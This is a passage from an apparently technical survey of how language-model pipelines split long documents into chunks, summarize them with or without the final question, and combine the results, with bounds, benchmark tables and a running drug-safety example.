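Suppose an ideal root with ideal reports would get 90% of the perfect score. The real root gets 95% of that from the same reports, and using real reports reduces the result to 80% of what it would otherwise be. The pipeline then gets 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68% of the perfect score. Replacing the leaves with a better model could raise this to at most about 86%. The blood-thinner question with short reports is an extreme case of task noise.

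Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 on six tasks with texts of about 128,000 tokens. The models had the question when they processed the chunks. The table compares scores from processing the whole text at once with the best scores from seven chunk sizes between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens. Scores range from 0 to 1, but the measure varies by task.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, whole text | GPT-4o-mini, chunks | Llama-3.1-70B, whole text | Llama-3.1-70B, chunks |
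|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarize a book | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Identify a masked speaker in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Chunking helped most when each part of the answer could be found in a single chunk. It did not help with identifying the speaker, which depends on how the characters talk to and about one another throughout the script. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.04 on that task with chunks of 1,000 tokens, and its score rose to 0.17 as the chunks grew to 64,000 tokens.

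Choosing the best of seven chunk sizes after seeing the scores makes chunking look somewhat better than it is, but the gains on the first two tasks are far too large for that to matter. The evidence about task noise is less clear. Nobody can observe the ideal leaf reports, so the researchers inferred task noise from how the scores changed with chunk size. On the speaker task, the models also did badly when they read the whole script, so the result partly reflects how hard the question was for them.

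The paper also proves that chunking outperforms a single reader once a text is long enough, provided that the single reader's losses grow faster than linearly with length and the losses per chunk stay bounded. These assumptions don't always hold. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, looked up values perfectly at every length up to 128,000 tokens, so its losses on that task hadn't begun to grow. The second assumption fails for matching problems, where a short report on each chunk isn't enough.

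### Regrouping and reordering chunks

The easiest fix is to have a program sort the drug file by patient before dividing it, so that each patient's prescriptions and symptoms are in the same chunk. Each leaf can then check its own patients for bleeding while on blood thinners and send a yes or no. This takes one bit per leaf instead of the thousands of bits that the matching needed before.

However, sorting requires knowing in advance which entries need matching, and each way of sorting separates other related entries. For example, sorting by patient scatters the results from a faulty laboratory machine across the whole file. Overlapping neighbouring chunks is a common compromise, but it reconnects only passages that were already close together. When Xu and colleagues added an overlap of 1,000 tokens to chunks of 16,000, Llama-3.1-70B's score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and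 its score on masked speakers stayed at 0.07.

Some systems keep the chunks as they are but change the order of reading. In Chain-of-Agents, models read one chunk each in sequence and pass on running notes, so a model whose chunk contains a weak signal also receives any earlier signal still in the notes. The notes have a length limit, and each model rewrites them, so the first signal may be dropped before the second appears.

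Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*, try to reduce this loss by having the models read related chunks close together. Their program measures how similar each pair of chunks is in meaning and links all the chunks into a tree with the highest total similarity. The models then read outwards from the chunk most similar to the question, one level of the tree at a time. Compared with reading in the original order, this raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about novels from 24.9% to 30.3% for Qwen-3-14B, from 65.2% to 70.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 82.8% to 85.1% for GPT-4.1. Reading the chunks in order of similarity to the question gave accuracies between these.

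The gains may be partly chance. In two follow-up comparisons on the same benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini scored about 73% with the original order, so its score varied by more than the reported improvement even though the method doesn't affect that order. In one of these comparisons, ranking chunks by similarity to the question did slightly better than the tree. Similarity is also a doubtful guide to what belongs together. A list of prescriptions and a description of a haemorrhage share little wording or subject matter, but the verdict may depend on reading them together.

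### Letting leaves consult one another

Leaves can also share their findings before the final verdict. In *Tree of Agents*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which five models each read one chunk, then write down their evidence and a provisional answer. Each model reads the others' notes and chooses which of their chunks to see. It reads these in several orders, updating its answer as it goes, and the five models then vote.

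In the drug case, the leaf that found the headaches could see the dizziness finding before voting, but only if the other leaf's notes include it. Exchanging notes therefore reduces the damage from leaves judging alone, but leaves still need to report findings that seem minor.

Yu and colleagues tested the system with Llama-3.1-8B on four-option questions about detective novels, in which clues are typically far apart. It answered 54.3% correctly, compared with 33.0% when the models voted without exchanging information and 25.3% for Chain-of-Agents. The comparison with Chain-of-Agents is unfair because that method used much smaller chunks; with chunks of 16,000 tokens, it reached 45.0%. With DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, the system's advantage over plain voting was smaller (57.3% to 46.7%). On a second set of questions about novels, DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same with the system (47.3%)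 as with Chain-of-Agents (48.0%).

Each test used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. On detective novels, the improvement over voting is large enough to suggest that the exchange helped. But the exchange can require a lot of computation, because a model can read four other chunks in 24 different orders and ten in over 3.6 million. The system reuses partial results and abandons unpromising orders, but the researchers still list the amount of computation as a limitation.

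### Reading the chunks again

Sometimes a finding in one chunk determines what matters in another. Suppose an early chunk of the drug file lists which patients received which batch, and a much later one reports that batch 7 was contaminated. Nothing in the early chunk shows that a leaf should keep the batch numbers. Once the root receives the report of contamination, it can send the leaves back to check which patients received batch 7.

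*PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a system around such second passes. A lead model that never sees the document sends a question to a separate reader for each chunk. Readers that find nothing relevant report this, and the lead model uses the other replies to choose its next question. It can repeat this up to 12 times, and every round covers the whole document. For example, it can find out which of two films had the director who died first by sending a question about who directed them, then one about when those people died.

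The researchers compared PARSER with systems that read a document once, in order, while updating a set of notes. In one test, they used the same 894,000-token documents twice, the second time reversing only the order of the relevant paragraphs, so that the facts needed later in the reasoning came first. Accuracy fell sharply for both one-pass systems and hardly changed for PARSER. The one-pass systems also did worse as the researchers put more text between two relevant paragraphs. These tests are convincing because everything else in the documents stayed the same.

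On questions that require linking several facts from Wikipedia, PARSER with a small 4-billion-parameter model answered 85.4% correctly at 896,000 tokens, versus 73.4% for the better one-pass system. The gap was under four points at 7,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from 2026, answered 78.9% correctly when it read all 896,000 tokens at once, so some recent models lose much less accuracy on long texts than those in the study by Xu and colleagues. On a second set of questions, which PARSER's lead model hadn't trained on, a version with 9 billion parameters averaged 88.5% across all lengths and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 88.2%. PARSER was clearly ahead only on the longest documents.

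Rereading every chunk in each round is wasteful if only a few matter. In *Long Context Scaling*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe XpandA, a system that lists unanswered questions with the chunks that raised them and uses the list to choose where to start rereading. This method scored almost as well as rereading everything and took 56.5% of the time.

Rereading helps a great deal when an answer depends on several facts, but it becomes less reliable as the chain of facts gets longer. Xiao and colleagues gave XpandA, a system that can reread its input, long lists of connections between points and asked which points lay a certain number of steps away. It succeeded in 62.4% of cases at two steps, 38.2% at four and 19.4% at eight. Chain-of-Agents, which reads only once, succeeded in 55.6%, 6.3% and 2.3%.

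A second pass also needs something to prompt it. The report of contamination gives the root a reason to ask about batch 7, but headaches and dizziness can't prompt a question if both leaves have omitted them as too minor.

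## Why a summarizer that cannot see the question misjudges relevance

Suppose a trial assigned each of 1,000 patients to the drug or a placebo by tossing a coin, and one chunk of the drug file contains only the resulting list. The regulator later wants to know which treatment a particular patient received. A *question-aware* leaf, which sees the final question while it summarizes, could answer with a single bit. A *question-blind* leaf doesn't see the question, so it has to prepare for one about any of the 1,000 patients. Papers often call these two kinds query-aware and query-agnostic.

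Even if the regulator accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time, that leaf needs at least about 531 bits. Before reading the summary, the regulator has one full bit of uncertainty about each patient. Being right 90% of the time still leaves some uncertainty, which information theorists calculate as

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits

The summary must therefore supply at least 0.531 bits about each patient. Because the coin tosses are independent, these minimums add up, so a summary of 1,000 patients needs at least 531 bits. Computer scientists call this the INDEX problem.

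| Chance of a right answer about any patient | Fewest bits if the leaf doesn't know the question |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 119 |
| 90% | 531 |
| 99% | 919 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

A simple way to reach 90% is to pass on the entries for 800 patients chosen at random, which takes 800 bits, and let the regulator guess the rest. More elaborate codes can get close to 531 bits, but no person could read them. Ordinary summaries are more like the simple method, since they keep some facts and drop others. With room for only 100 bits, the simple method gives the right answer 55% of the time, and even the best code can't exceed about 68%.

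The bound applies only if the leaf has to write its summary before the question arrives. If the regulator can send the question to the leaf, naming the patient takes ten bits and the answer takes one.

Most facts in a real file are easier to guess than coin tosses. If 1% of patients had liver injuries, a regulator who assumed that nobody did would be right about 99% of them without any summary, but wrong about every injured patient, and those are the patients a safety question is most likely to concern.

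### Keeping every later decision open

A question-blind leaf could try to omit only details that could never matter to any decision, but this is a demanding standard. Rianne de Heide (2026), in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, proves that a summary preserves the best attainable result for every later decision if and only if it is a *sufficient statistic*. A summary is sufficient if, given the summary, the probabilities of the details it omits are the same whatever the truth is. Only such a summary has zero decision loss for every possible table of losses. The proof is direct, and the result is a special case of work in the 1950s by Blackwell and another statistician, R. R. Bahadur.

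Suppose 100 patients take a drug, each has the same independent chance of a headache, and 12 of them get one. The number 12 is enough for any decision that depends on that chance. Every group of 12 patients was equally likely to be the one with headaches, whether the drug causes them often or rarely, so the names add no information about the chance. But if the chance might differ between men and women, the summary needs a separate count for each. If it might differ for every patient, the summary has to keep the whole list.

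If a summary is sufficient, a reader can use it to make up a complete file by filling in the missing details at random. The made-up file probably won't match the real one, but whatever the truth about the drug, each possible file comes up exactly as often as it would in reality. The reader can therefore apply the best decision rule for the real file to the made-up one and do just as well on average.

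Now suppose that no method of filling in the details gives the right probabilities under every possible truth. The sets of probabilities that a reader could produce from the summary form a convex shape, because the reader can always mix two methods at random. The real probabilities are a point outside this shape, so a flat surface can separate the two. That surface defines a table of losses for a decision in which each action is to name a possible file. Somebody who has the real file and names it does better on this decision than anybody who has only the summary, so the summary fails for at least one decision. The last step is to show that a summary is sufficient exactly when a reader can recreate the right probabilities from it.

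How much a sufficient summary can leave out depends on what is uncertain. If the only question is whether the drug is safe or harmful, the log-likelihood ratio from the previous section is sufficient for every decision that depends only on the answer, whatever the losses. When there are different kinds of harm, the ratio is no longer sufficient for every decision. The table gives invented probabilities for two possible chunks.

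| | Drug is safe | Drug harms the liver | Drug harms the heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk reports only headaches | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Chunk reports only dizziness | 10% | 10% | 20% |

If the two kinds of harm are equally common, each chunk is 1.5 times as likely for a harmful drug as for a safe one. A summarizer could therefore replace either chunk with "one minor symptom" without losing anything relevant to the approval decision. But if the regulator later asks which organ doctors should monitor, headaches indicate that liver damage is twice as likely as heart damage, and dizziness indicates the reverse. In general, two chunks can share a sufficient summary only if the ratio between their probabilities is the same under every possible truth. Here, the ratio of the probability of headaches to that of dizziness is 2 for a safe drug, 4 for one that harms the liver and 1 for one that harms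 the heart.

If no two possible files pass this test, a sufficient summary can put the file in another form, but each possible file must still have a different summary. This is true of the list of coin tosses if any patient's treatment might matter later.

As de Heide points out, the theorem sets an extreme standard, because the summary must preserve the best result exactly and for every finite decision problem. Shorter summaries may be possible if a small loss is acceptable or if only certain decisions could arise. The theorem also doesn't quantify how much an insufficient summary loses, and the decision constructed in the proof may be one nobody would ever face. A regulator has a limited number of decisions to make about a drug, so the theorem is a poor reason to give up on summarizing, though it is a good reason to distrust a summary presented as suitable for every purpose.

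The same paper shows that keeping questions open can also require collecting more evidence. Suppose a researcher takes measurements to settle several yes-or-no questions, each measurement bears on only one of them, and somebody chooses which question matters only after the measurements stop. If settling one question with a given error rate takes 50 measurements on average, keeping 12 equally difficult questions open takes exactly 600. The researcher can't reduce this number by choosing cleverly what to measure next. De Heide warns that not knowing the question doesn't always require this many more measurements, because real observations often bear on several questions at once. A blood test, for example, can show damage to both the liver and the kidneys.

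### Guessing which questions will come up

A leaf that doesn't know the question may still know which questions are likely. It can then aim for a low average loss:

expected decision loss = sum over questions *q* of P(*q*) × D*q*

P(*q*) is the chance that somebody will ask question *q*, and D*q* is the summary's decision loss if they do.

This can make the summary much shorter. Suppose ten of the 1,000 patients in the coin-toss trial died, and there is a 90% chance that the regulator will ask about one of them. If the regulator already knows who died, the leaf can pass on those ten entries in ten bits. The regulator will then always be right about those ten patients and right half the time about the others, for an average of 95%. To be right 95% of the time about every patient, the regulator would need at least 714 bits.

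The summary saves space only by leaving out the other 990 patients, so if the regulator asks about one of them, the answer is a guess. The average also depends on the leaf's estimate of what people will ask. If only half of the questions turn out to be about the patients who died, the share of right answers falls from 95% to 75%.

Rare questions can also have the highest stakes. Suppose a leaf has room for only one of two tables. The first breaks down side effects by age, which helps with a common question about dosage. The second lists the batch each patient received, which helps only if a batch turns out to be contaminated.

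| | Chance of the question | Value of the table if it comes up | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects by age | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Batch numbers | 2% | 200 | 4 |

A leaf that kept whatever people ask about most often would keep the first table, although the second, which has the batch numbers, is worth more on average. But if the chance of contamination were 1% instead of 2%, the batch numbers would be worth only 2, and the leaf should drop them. Few people could say confidently which figure is right. If the leaf drops the batch numbers and a batch is contaminated, the regulator loses the full 200, even if dropping them was the better choice on average.

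A summarizer that can't estimate how likely each question is could instead list plausible questions and limit the loss on each. This protects rare questions on the list but makes the summary longer, and it doesn't help with questions that nobody thought to include.

### The best possible compression with and without the question

Some of the clearest measurements of how much seeing the question helps come from work on prompt compression, which shortens the text given to a language model to save time and money. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) calculated how well any compressor could do with and without the question. For each average amount of text kept, they found the lowest achievable loss, measured by how often the model answered wrongly or how little probability it gave the right answer.

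Information theorists usually assume they can design both the sender and the receiver. Here the receiver was an existing language model that the compressor couldn't change, so the limits apply to that particular model.

One of the strings in the study's test data, 110011111, shows how the two limits differ. Suppose there are only two questions, equally common: how many 1s the string contains, and how many 0s. Suppose the model answers by counting the digits it receives. A question-aware compressor can send the seven 1s for the first question and the two 0s for the second. On average it sends half the string, and the model always answers correctly.

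A question-blind compressor has to send the same message for both questions, and only a message with all nine digits gives the right answer to both. The shortest message that gives the right answer to one of them is just the two 0s. The compressor can send half of the digits on average by sending the full string 36% of the time and the two 0s the other 64%. The model then gets 32% of the answers wrong, and no other blind strategy for this string does better at that average length.

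The general calculation is a linear program, which minimizes a sum under constraints that are also sums. The unknowns are the probabilities that the compressor turns each text into each shorter version. The question-blind limit uses one set of probabilities per text and averages the loss over the questions people might ask. The question-aware limit uses a separate set for each combination of text and question. The program is too large to solve directly, so Nagle and colleagues add a penalty for length. For each text, their algorithm picks the version with the lowest total of loss and penalty, and it adjusts the penalty until the average length fits the budget.

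A question-aware compressor can also produce longer outputs for difficult questions and shorter ones for easy questions, so requiring the same length for every question can raise the average loss.

To compute the limits exactly, the researchers used strings of only four to ten 0s and 1s, in which each digit had a 90% chance of repeating the previous one. The seven questions asked for:

- the number of 1s
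- the number of 0s
- the parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even)
- the length of the longest run of identical digits
- whether the string is a palindrome
- the number of switches between 0 and 1
- the next digit.

Mistral 7B, a small language model trained further on this task, answered the questions. The test set had 200 examples of each.

The question-aware limit was clearly better than the question-blind one, and most existing methods were far from both. LLMLingua-2, which predicts which tokens to keep, did worse than QuerySelect, a version of the same method that also sees the question. Adaptive QuerySelect, which sees the question and also decides how much of each text to keep, was the only method tested that beat the question-blind limit. The other methods that see the question did no better on average than a perfect method could without it, so having the question doesn't guarantee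 that a compressor uses it well.

Seeing the question also helped more for some questions than for others. For one of the seven, the important digits were those next to a switch between 0 and 1. Switches are rare in these strings, so methods that keep the least predictable tokens kept the right digits without seeing the question. LLMLingua-2 and QuerySelect performed identically on it. A rule that ignores the question can work well when the surprising parts of a text are also the parts the reader needs. In a drug file, such a rule would probably keep an unexpected death but might drop a routine table of batch numbers.

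Nagle and colleagues then tested ten short English sentences with four questions each, shortening the sentences only by deleting tokens. The best question-blind versions used about 40% fewer tokens than the full sentences and produced much better answers. The best question-aware versions did so with about 70% fewer. The sample is small, and the limits are optimistic because the calculation uses the correct answers to find the version that works best with this model, which a real compressor couldn't do. Part of the question-aware advantage on the binary strings may have a similar cause, since a compressor that knows the question can work out the answer and send whatever short string makes the model give it.

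Exact limits are impossible to compute for longer texts, because deleting tokens from a 100-token text can produce 2^100 versions. For a set of story summaries hundreds of tokens long, the researchers searched up to about 4,000 versions of each. Existing methods did much worse than the best question-aware versions from this search, and the true limit could be even better.

The compressors in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have come closer to the limits. Better compressors wouldn't change the gap between the limits, which depends on the texts, the questions and the reader. Later systems have tried to avoid the question-blind limit by passing the question to the leaves. Other researchers have studied what models keep when they aren't given a question.

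### What language models keep by default

A model told only to "summarize" must still choose what to keep, and its choices amount to an implicit guess about what readers want to know. *What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied these choices in seven models, using news articles, chat messages and French call-centre conversations. Each model summarized each text at ten lengths, from 10 to 100 words. The researchers scored each word by the share of the ten summaries that contained it, assuming that a model keeps what it treats as most important even when space is short.

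Names and main events scored highest. In the news articles, words such as "Palestinian", "court" and "criminal" scored 0.9 or more, and supporting details such as "investigate" and "jurisdiction" scored around 0.5. "But", "if" and "whether" scored 0.2 or less. About half of all the scores were 0.1, meaning the word appeared in only one of the ten summaries.

These priorities suit a reader who wants to know what a news story is about. They suit a regulator less well, since "the drug is safe if patients avoid alcohol" means something different without its second half. However, the low scores for "but" and "if" are weak evidence that models drop conditions, because a summary can express a condition in other words and grammatical words like these carry little meaning by themselves. "If" had a middling score in the chat messages, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of such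 words could be improved. The experiments described earlier, in which summaries lost caveats and restrictions, are better evidence.

The models also tended to favour words from early in a text, especially in news articles, which usually put the main facts first. But a drug file may have its most important finding in an appendix.

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, tracked facts instead of single words. Some of their texts, 200 abstracts of clinical trials, were close to the drug case. They had 13 models summarize these abstracts at lengths from 10 to 200 words. They then drew up 21 questions that such summaries typically answer and measured how much of each answer remained at each length.

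Even the shortest summaries usually covered what a trial was about and which condition it treated. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A leaf with a small word limit might therefore report that a trial tested a drug for high blood pressure but leave out how strong the evidence was. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly consistently, so the models didn't simply ignore unusual topics.

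Three physicians rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how important it was for a summary to answer each question. All three gave the significant statistical results a 5. The models rated these results 4.0 when asked, but their summaries covered them at a level equivalent to only 2.5. The summaries covered the trial's main treatment better, at 4.2, compared with ratings of 5.0 from the physicians and 4.8 from the models.

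Across the four kinds of text in the study, the rank correlation between what the models kept and what people rated as important averaged only 0.24. The raters also disagreed with each other (the correlation was 0.46 among physicians and 0.16 among astrophysicists), so no summary could have matched all of them. They rated questions in general and didn't write summaries themselves. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may keep different information.

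A model's ratings of importance do not reliably predict what its summaries will leave out. The correlation between the models' ratings and their summaries averaged 0.33, with a maximum of 0.56 for any model. The summaries were far more consistent than the ratings. When a model summarized the same texts again, the ranking of the questions by how well its summaries answered them hardly changed.

Using a different model for some of the leaves may not help much, because models have broadly similar priorities. Zhou and colleagues found that the models resembled one another more than they resembled older summarizing methods, and that models from the same family were especially alike. Trienes and colleagues also found broad agreement, but models from the same family weren't consistently more alike. Models with similar priorities can still reach different verdicts, as Lee and colleagues found with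 company disclosures. But if every model treats batch numbers as background, a second model will probably leave them out too. Trienes and colleagues advise users to tell the model explicitly which content matters.

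## Passing the question down to the leaves

The most direct way to tell a leaf what matters is to give it the question. Systems do this in several ways, which differ in what a leaf receives with its chunk and what it returns. The table shows each one for the drug file.

| Design | What the leaf receives with its chunk | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| The final question, word for word | "Should the regulator approve this drug?" | Its own answer, or the passages that look relevant |
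| A question rewritten for the leaf | "How strong is each sign of harm in this chunk?" | The strength of each sign |
| The question and earlier findings | The final question, with notes from previous leaves | Updated notes |
| Sub-questions on demand | A question the root has just written, such as "Which patients received batch 7?" | The answer to that question |

### The question word for word

The easiest approach is to pass the question down unchanged. *Read As Human* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RAM that cuts a text into 50-token segments and processes each one alongside the question. It keeps the segments most similar to the question in full and reduces each of the others to a single vector, a list of numbers that the answering model reads in place of a word. If the target is a quarter of the length of a 16,000-token text, RAM keeps 80 of the 320 segments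 word for word and reduces the other 240 to one vector each, so the model reads the equivalent of 4,240 tokens.

Passing the question down works well when a leaf can recognise the relevant evidence from the question alone, but less well when the question leads to the evidence only through other facts. *TopoCompress* (Asante and Li, 2026) gives the example of a question about the president of a newly independent country, which the question identifies only as a member of a truth and friendship commission with "the country that eats Kemplang". Kemplang is an Indonesian cracker, the commission is between Indonesia and East Timor, and the answer is Francisco Guterres. The passage that names him mentions neither the cracker nor the commission, and it ranked 14th for relevance to the question, while a passage about the first president of a different country ranked 3rd.

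TopoCompress tries to correct this by spreading relevance between passages that are similar or adjacent, which raised the passage naming Guterres to 7th. Without this step, scores on three sets of questions that require linking facts fell by 0.6% to 14.1%, depending on the questions, the answering model and the length limit, though most of the drops were small.

### A different question for each leaf

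Sometimes the final question is the wrong one to ask a leaf, even if the leaf answers it perfectly. One example is the earlier problem of finding the second-smallest number in a divided list, shown here with three chunks.

| Chunk | Second-smallest number | Two smallest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 5, 31 | 12 | 5, 12 |
| 7, 40, 9 | 9 | 7, 9 |
| 22, 3, 18 | 18 | 3, 18 |

The correct answer is 5, which is missing from the leaves' answers to the final question (12, 9 and 18). Asking each leaf for its two smallest numbers always works, because only one number in the whole list comes before the second-smallest, so the second-smallest must be among the first two in its own chunk.

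The earlier rule about what a leaf must distinguish gives a quick check on a leaf question. If the first chunk were 12, 11 and 31, its second-smallest number would still be 12, but the correct answer for the whole list would change from 5 to 7, so the final question fails this check as a leaf question. The same check applies to every layer, so a summarizer in the middle of the pipeline must also pass on two numbers, and only the root should reduce them to one.

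Small ambiguities in the question can also change what a leaf must return. Suppose one chunk contains 3, 3 and 8, and another contains only 9. If repeated numbers count once, the second-smallest number is 8. A leaf that returns "3, 3" loses the 8, so the leaf has to be asked for the two smallest *different* numbers.

Xu and colleagues included a number-finding task like this one in their tests of divided reading. They had a separate model, the planner, turn the original instructions into one set for the leaves and another for the root. For the second-smallest number, the planner told each leaf to return its two smallest. On both tasks the researchers examined, the planner's instructions led to visibly higher scores than instructions that had each leaf solve the original problem for its own chunk.

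A planner can also write a bad question. In one of the paper's examples, the final question asked how people were most likely to dress for a master's graduation and gave four options. The planner told each leaf to concentrate on details relevant to "one specific option", without specifying which. A leaf with evidence for two options might then report only one of them, and its report to the root would not show that anything was missing. Xu and colleagues let the planner revise its instructions after seeing some wrong answers, but they warn that too many revisions on the same examples would overfit the instructions to them.

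The question in the drug case needs the same kind of rewriting. If ten leaves each find one weak signal, all ten would answer yes to "should the regulator approve this drug?" Each leaf should instead report how strong its signal is, so the root can add up the strengths.

The leaf question must also cover signals that are absent. Suppose the regulator is checking for three independent weak signals, and the leaves find headaches and dizziness but no rashes. On the logarithmic scale, the two signals add 0.81 and the missing one subtracts 0.13. The total of 0.68 is just short of the 0.75 needed for rejection and corresponds to a 9.4% chance of harm, so the regulator should approve the drug. If the leaves had reported only the signals they found, the root would have calculated 10.6% and rejected the drug. A suitable leaf question is: "For each sign of harm on this list, say whether you found it,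 how much more common it is with harmful drugs than with safe ones, and which patients it concerns. Add any other sign of harm you find." The patients' names let the root avoid counting the same headaches twice.

The root can also recalculate the verdict from the same reports if the regulator later decides that approving a harmful drug would lose 1,500 instead of 900.

### Notes from earlier chunks

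A leaf can also receive running notes on what previous leaves have found, as in Chain-of-Agents, described earlier. The root answers from the last version of the notes. For the second-smallest number, the notes need to contain only the two smallest numbers so far. For the drug, they could contain a running total and a list of the patients already counted, so that a leaf doesn't count the same patients' headaches again when they appear in another report.

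How much the notes must contain depends on the order of the chunks. In the earlier example of matching patients on blood thinners with the twelve who had internal bleeding, the notes need only twelve names if the list of bleeding patients comes first. If the list of patients on blood thinners comes first, the notes may need thousands, because that leaf has no record of who bled.

Reading in sequence is also slower. If each leaf takes ten seconds, 20 leaves finish in ten seconds when run in parallel, but take more than three minutes if each must wait for the previous leaf's notes.

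### Waiting for the question before summarizing

Some systems introduce the question only after they have written a first set of summaries. GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, was designed for broad questions about a large collection of documents, such as what its main themes are. Before anyone asks a question, a language model reads every chunk and lists the people, places and other things in it, along with the relationships between them. A program links these into a network and divides it into groups of closely connected items, and the model writes a summary of each group. When a question arrives, the model writes a partial answer from each batch of summaries and rates how helpful that answer is. It then combines the most helpful partial answers.

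The question therefore reaches the group summaries but not the leaves, which the model processed before the question was asked. In the drug file, one group might cover liver injuries and another the hospitals in the trial. A question about contamination would reach both, but neither summary would contain the batch numbers if the model left them out when it first read the chunks.

LazyGraphRAG, which Microsoft announced later in 2024, does not summarize anything until someone asks a question. Beforehand, it uses simple language processing, without a large language model, to pick out noun phrases and record which ones occur together. When a question comes in, a model breaks it into narrower questions, and the system ranks the chunks by similarity to them. The model then checks the most promising chunks for relevance, up to a fixed limit, and extracts the claims that bear on the question. The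 batch numbers are still available because nothing has been summarized away. However, the model may never read a chunk if neither its wording nor its links to other chunks suggest it is relevant.

### Questions issued by the root

When the root can query the leaves more than once, each leaf can often send much less. Suppose the root must find the median, or 501st smallest, of 1,001 whole numbers between 1 and a million. In a single pass, each leaf might have to return up to 501 numbers. With several rounds, the root can instead have every leaf count how many of its numbers are 500,000 or less. If the counts add up to at least 501, the median is in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds are enough, and each leaf returns only one count per round.

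*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets a model choose such questions itself. The system stores the source as a variable in a programming environment, outside the text that the root model reads. The root starts with only basic information about the source, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to search the source, cut out parts of it and send them to other models with a question. The code can do this in a loop, for example to send the same question with each of a thousand records. The code also stores the results as variables, and the root receives only a short extract of anything the code prints.

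The researchers tested this with GPT-5 as the root and GPT-5-mini answering the sub-questions. They compared it with GPT-5 reading the text directly and with a system that relied on compaction. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Root with code only | Root with code and sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
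| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the research questions, most of the gain came from keeping the documents outside the model and searching them with code. OpenCode, a coding assistant that could search the same documents in a file, scored slightly higher, at 94.0. Sub-questions mattered more for classifying and counting, where nearly every entry affects the answer and keyword search isn't enough. They also helped with finding pairs of entries, a task similar to matching patients on blood thinners with patients who bled. The root can have other models classify each entry and then use code to compare the results, so no single model needs all the entries in its context.

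The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair because a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did the summarizing to save money. The pairs task also had only 20 questions. But the gap between 0.1 and 58.0 is too large to be due to chance, and GPT-5 got the same low score when it read the whole text itself.

Results depended heavily on how well the root wrote code. Sub-models can also be allowed to write code and ask their own sub-questions. Allowing up to three levels of this raised GPT-5's score for finding pairs from 58.0 to 76.0, but it lowered the score for classifying and counting from 48.0 to 32.0 with Qwen3-Coder, which made more programming errors. How the root first divided the task also had a lasting effect, although the root often recovered from a bad start.

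In a related test on difficult reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% with the recursive system. The root can pass down any question, but it has to work out which ones to choose. When the researchers added hints on how to break the problems down, the system solved 65.6%. On the mathematics problems, the system solved 5.6% without the hints and 32.0% with them, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5.2 alone.

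TopoCompress has an optional feature that applies the same idea on a smaller scale. After the system has used half of the permitted length, GPT-5-mini checks whether the selected passages are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it writes a follow-up question, which the system uses to choose more passages. This can happen at most twice. With a limit of 500 tokens and GPT-5-mini also giving the answers, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 51.4 to 54.6. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, it hardly changed (59.7 to 59.9), probably because the first selection already included most of the evidence. When the smaller Qwen3-8B gave the answers, the score fell slightly at 2,000 tokens.

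Later work trains models to write sub-questions instead of relying on instructions. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model using their system, and its scores on the four tasks improved by a median of 28%. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a simpler version without a programming environment. A model pauses its work and writes a sub-question, which starts a new computation. That computation receives only the sub-question and returns only its answer, so the sub-question has to include any evidence needed to answer it. If a regulator's model wrote "is this patient at risk?" without including the patient's prescriptions, it would get a useless reply. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how models learn to work through sub-questions in this way.

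### Larger summarizers or larger readers

A pipeline's developer also has to decide whether to spend more on the leaves or on the root. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with pairs of models. A compressor read a document and the question and wrote a summary, and a predictor answered from that summary.

The researchers wanted to measure the quality of a summary without running the predictor. They used mutual information, which is how much the summary reduces uncertainty about the document it came from. Their estimate for each summary *z* of a document *x* is

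log [ P(*z* given *x*) ÷ average of P(*z* given *x′*) over all documents *x′* ]

They average this over many summaries, calculating every probability for the same question. Suppose there are four documents, and a model would write a particular summary with probability 0.08 from the right document and 0.02 from each of the others. The average is 0.035, so the summary carries log₂(0.08 ÷ 0.035), or about 1.2 bits. The maximum for four documents is 2 bits, which is enough to identify the right one with certainty.

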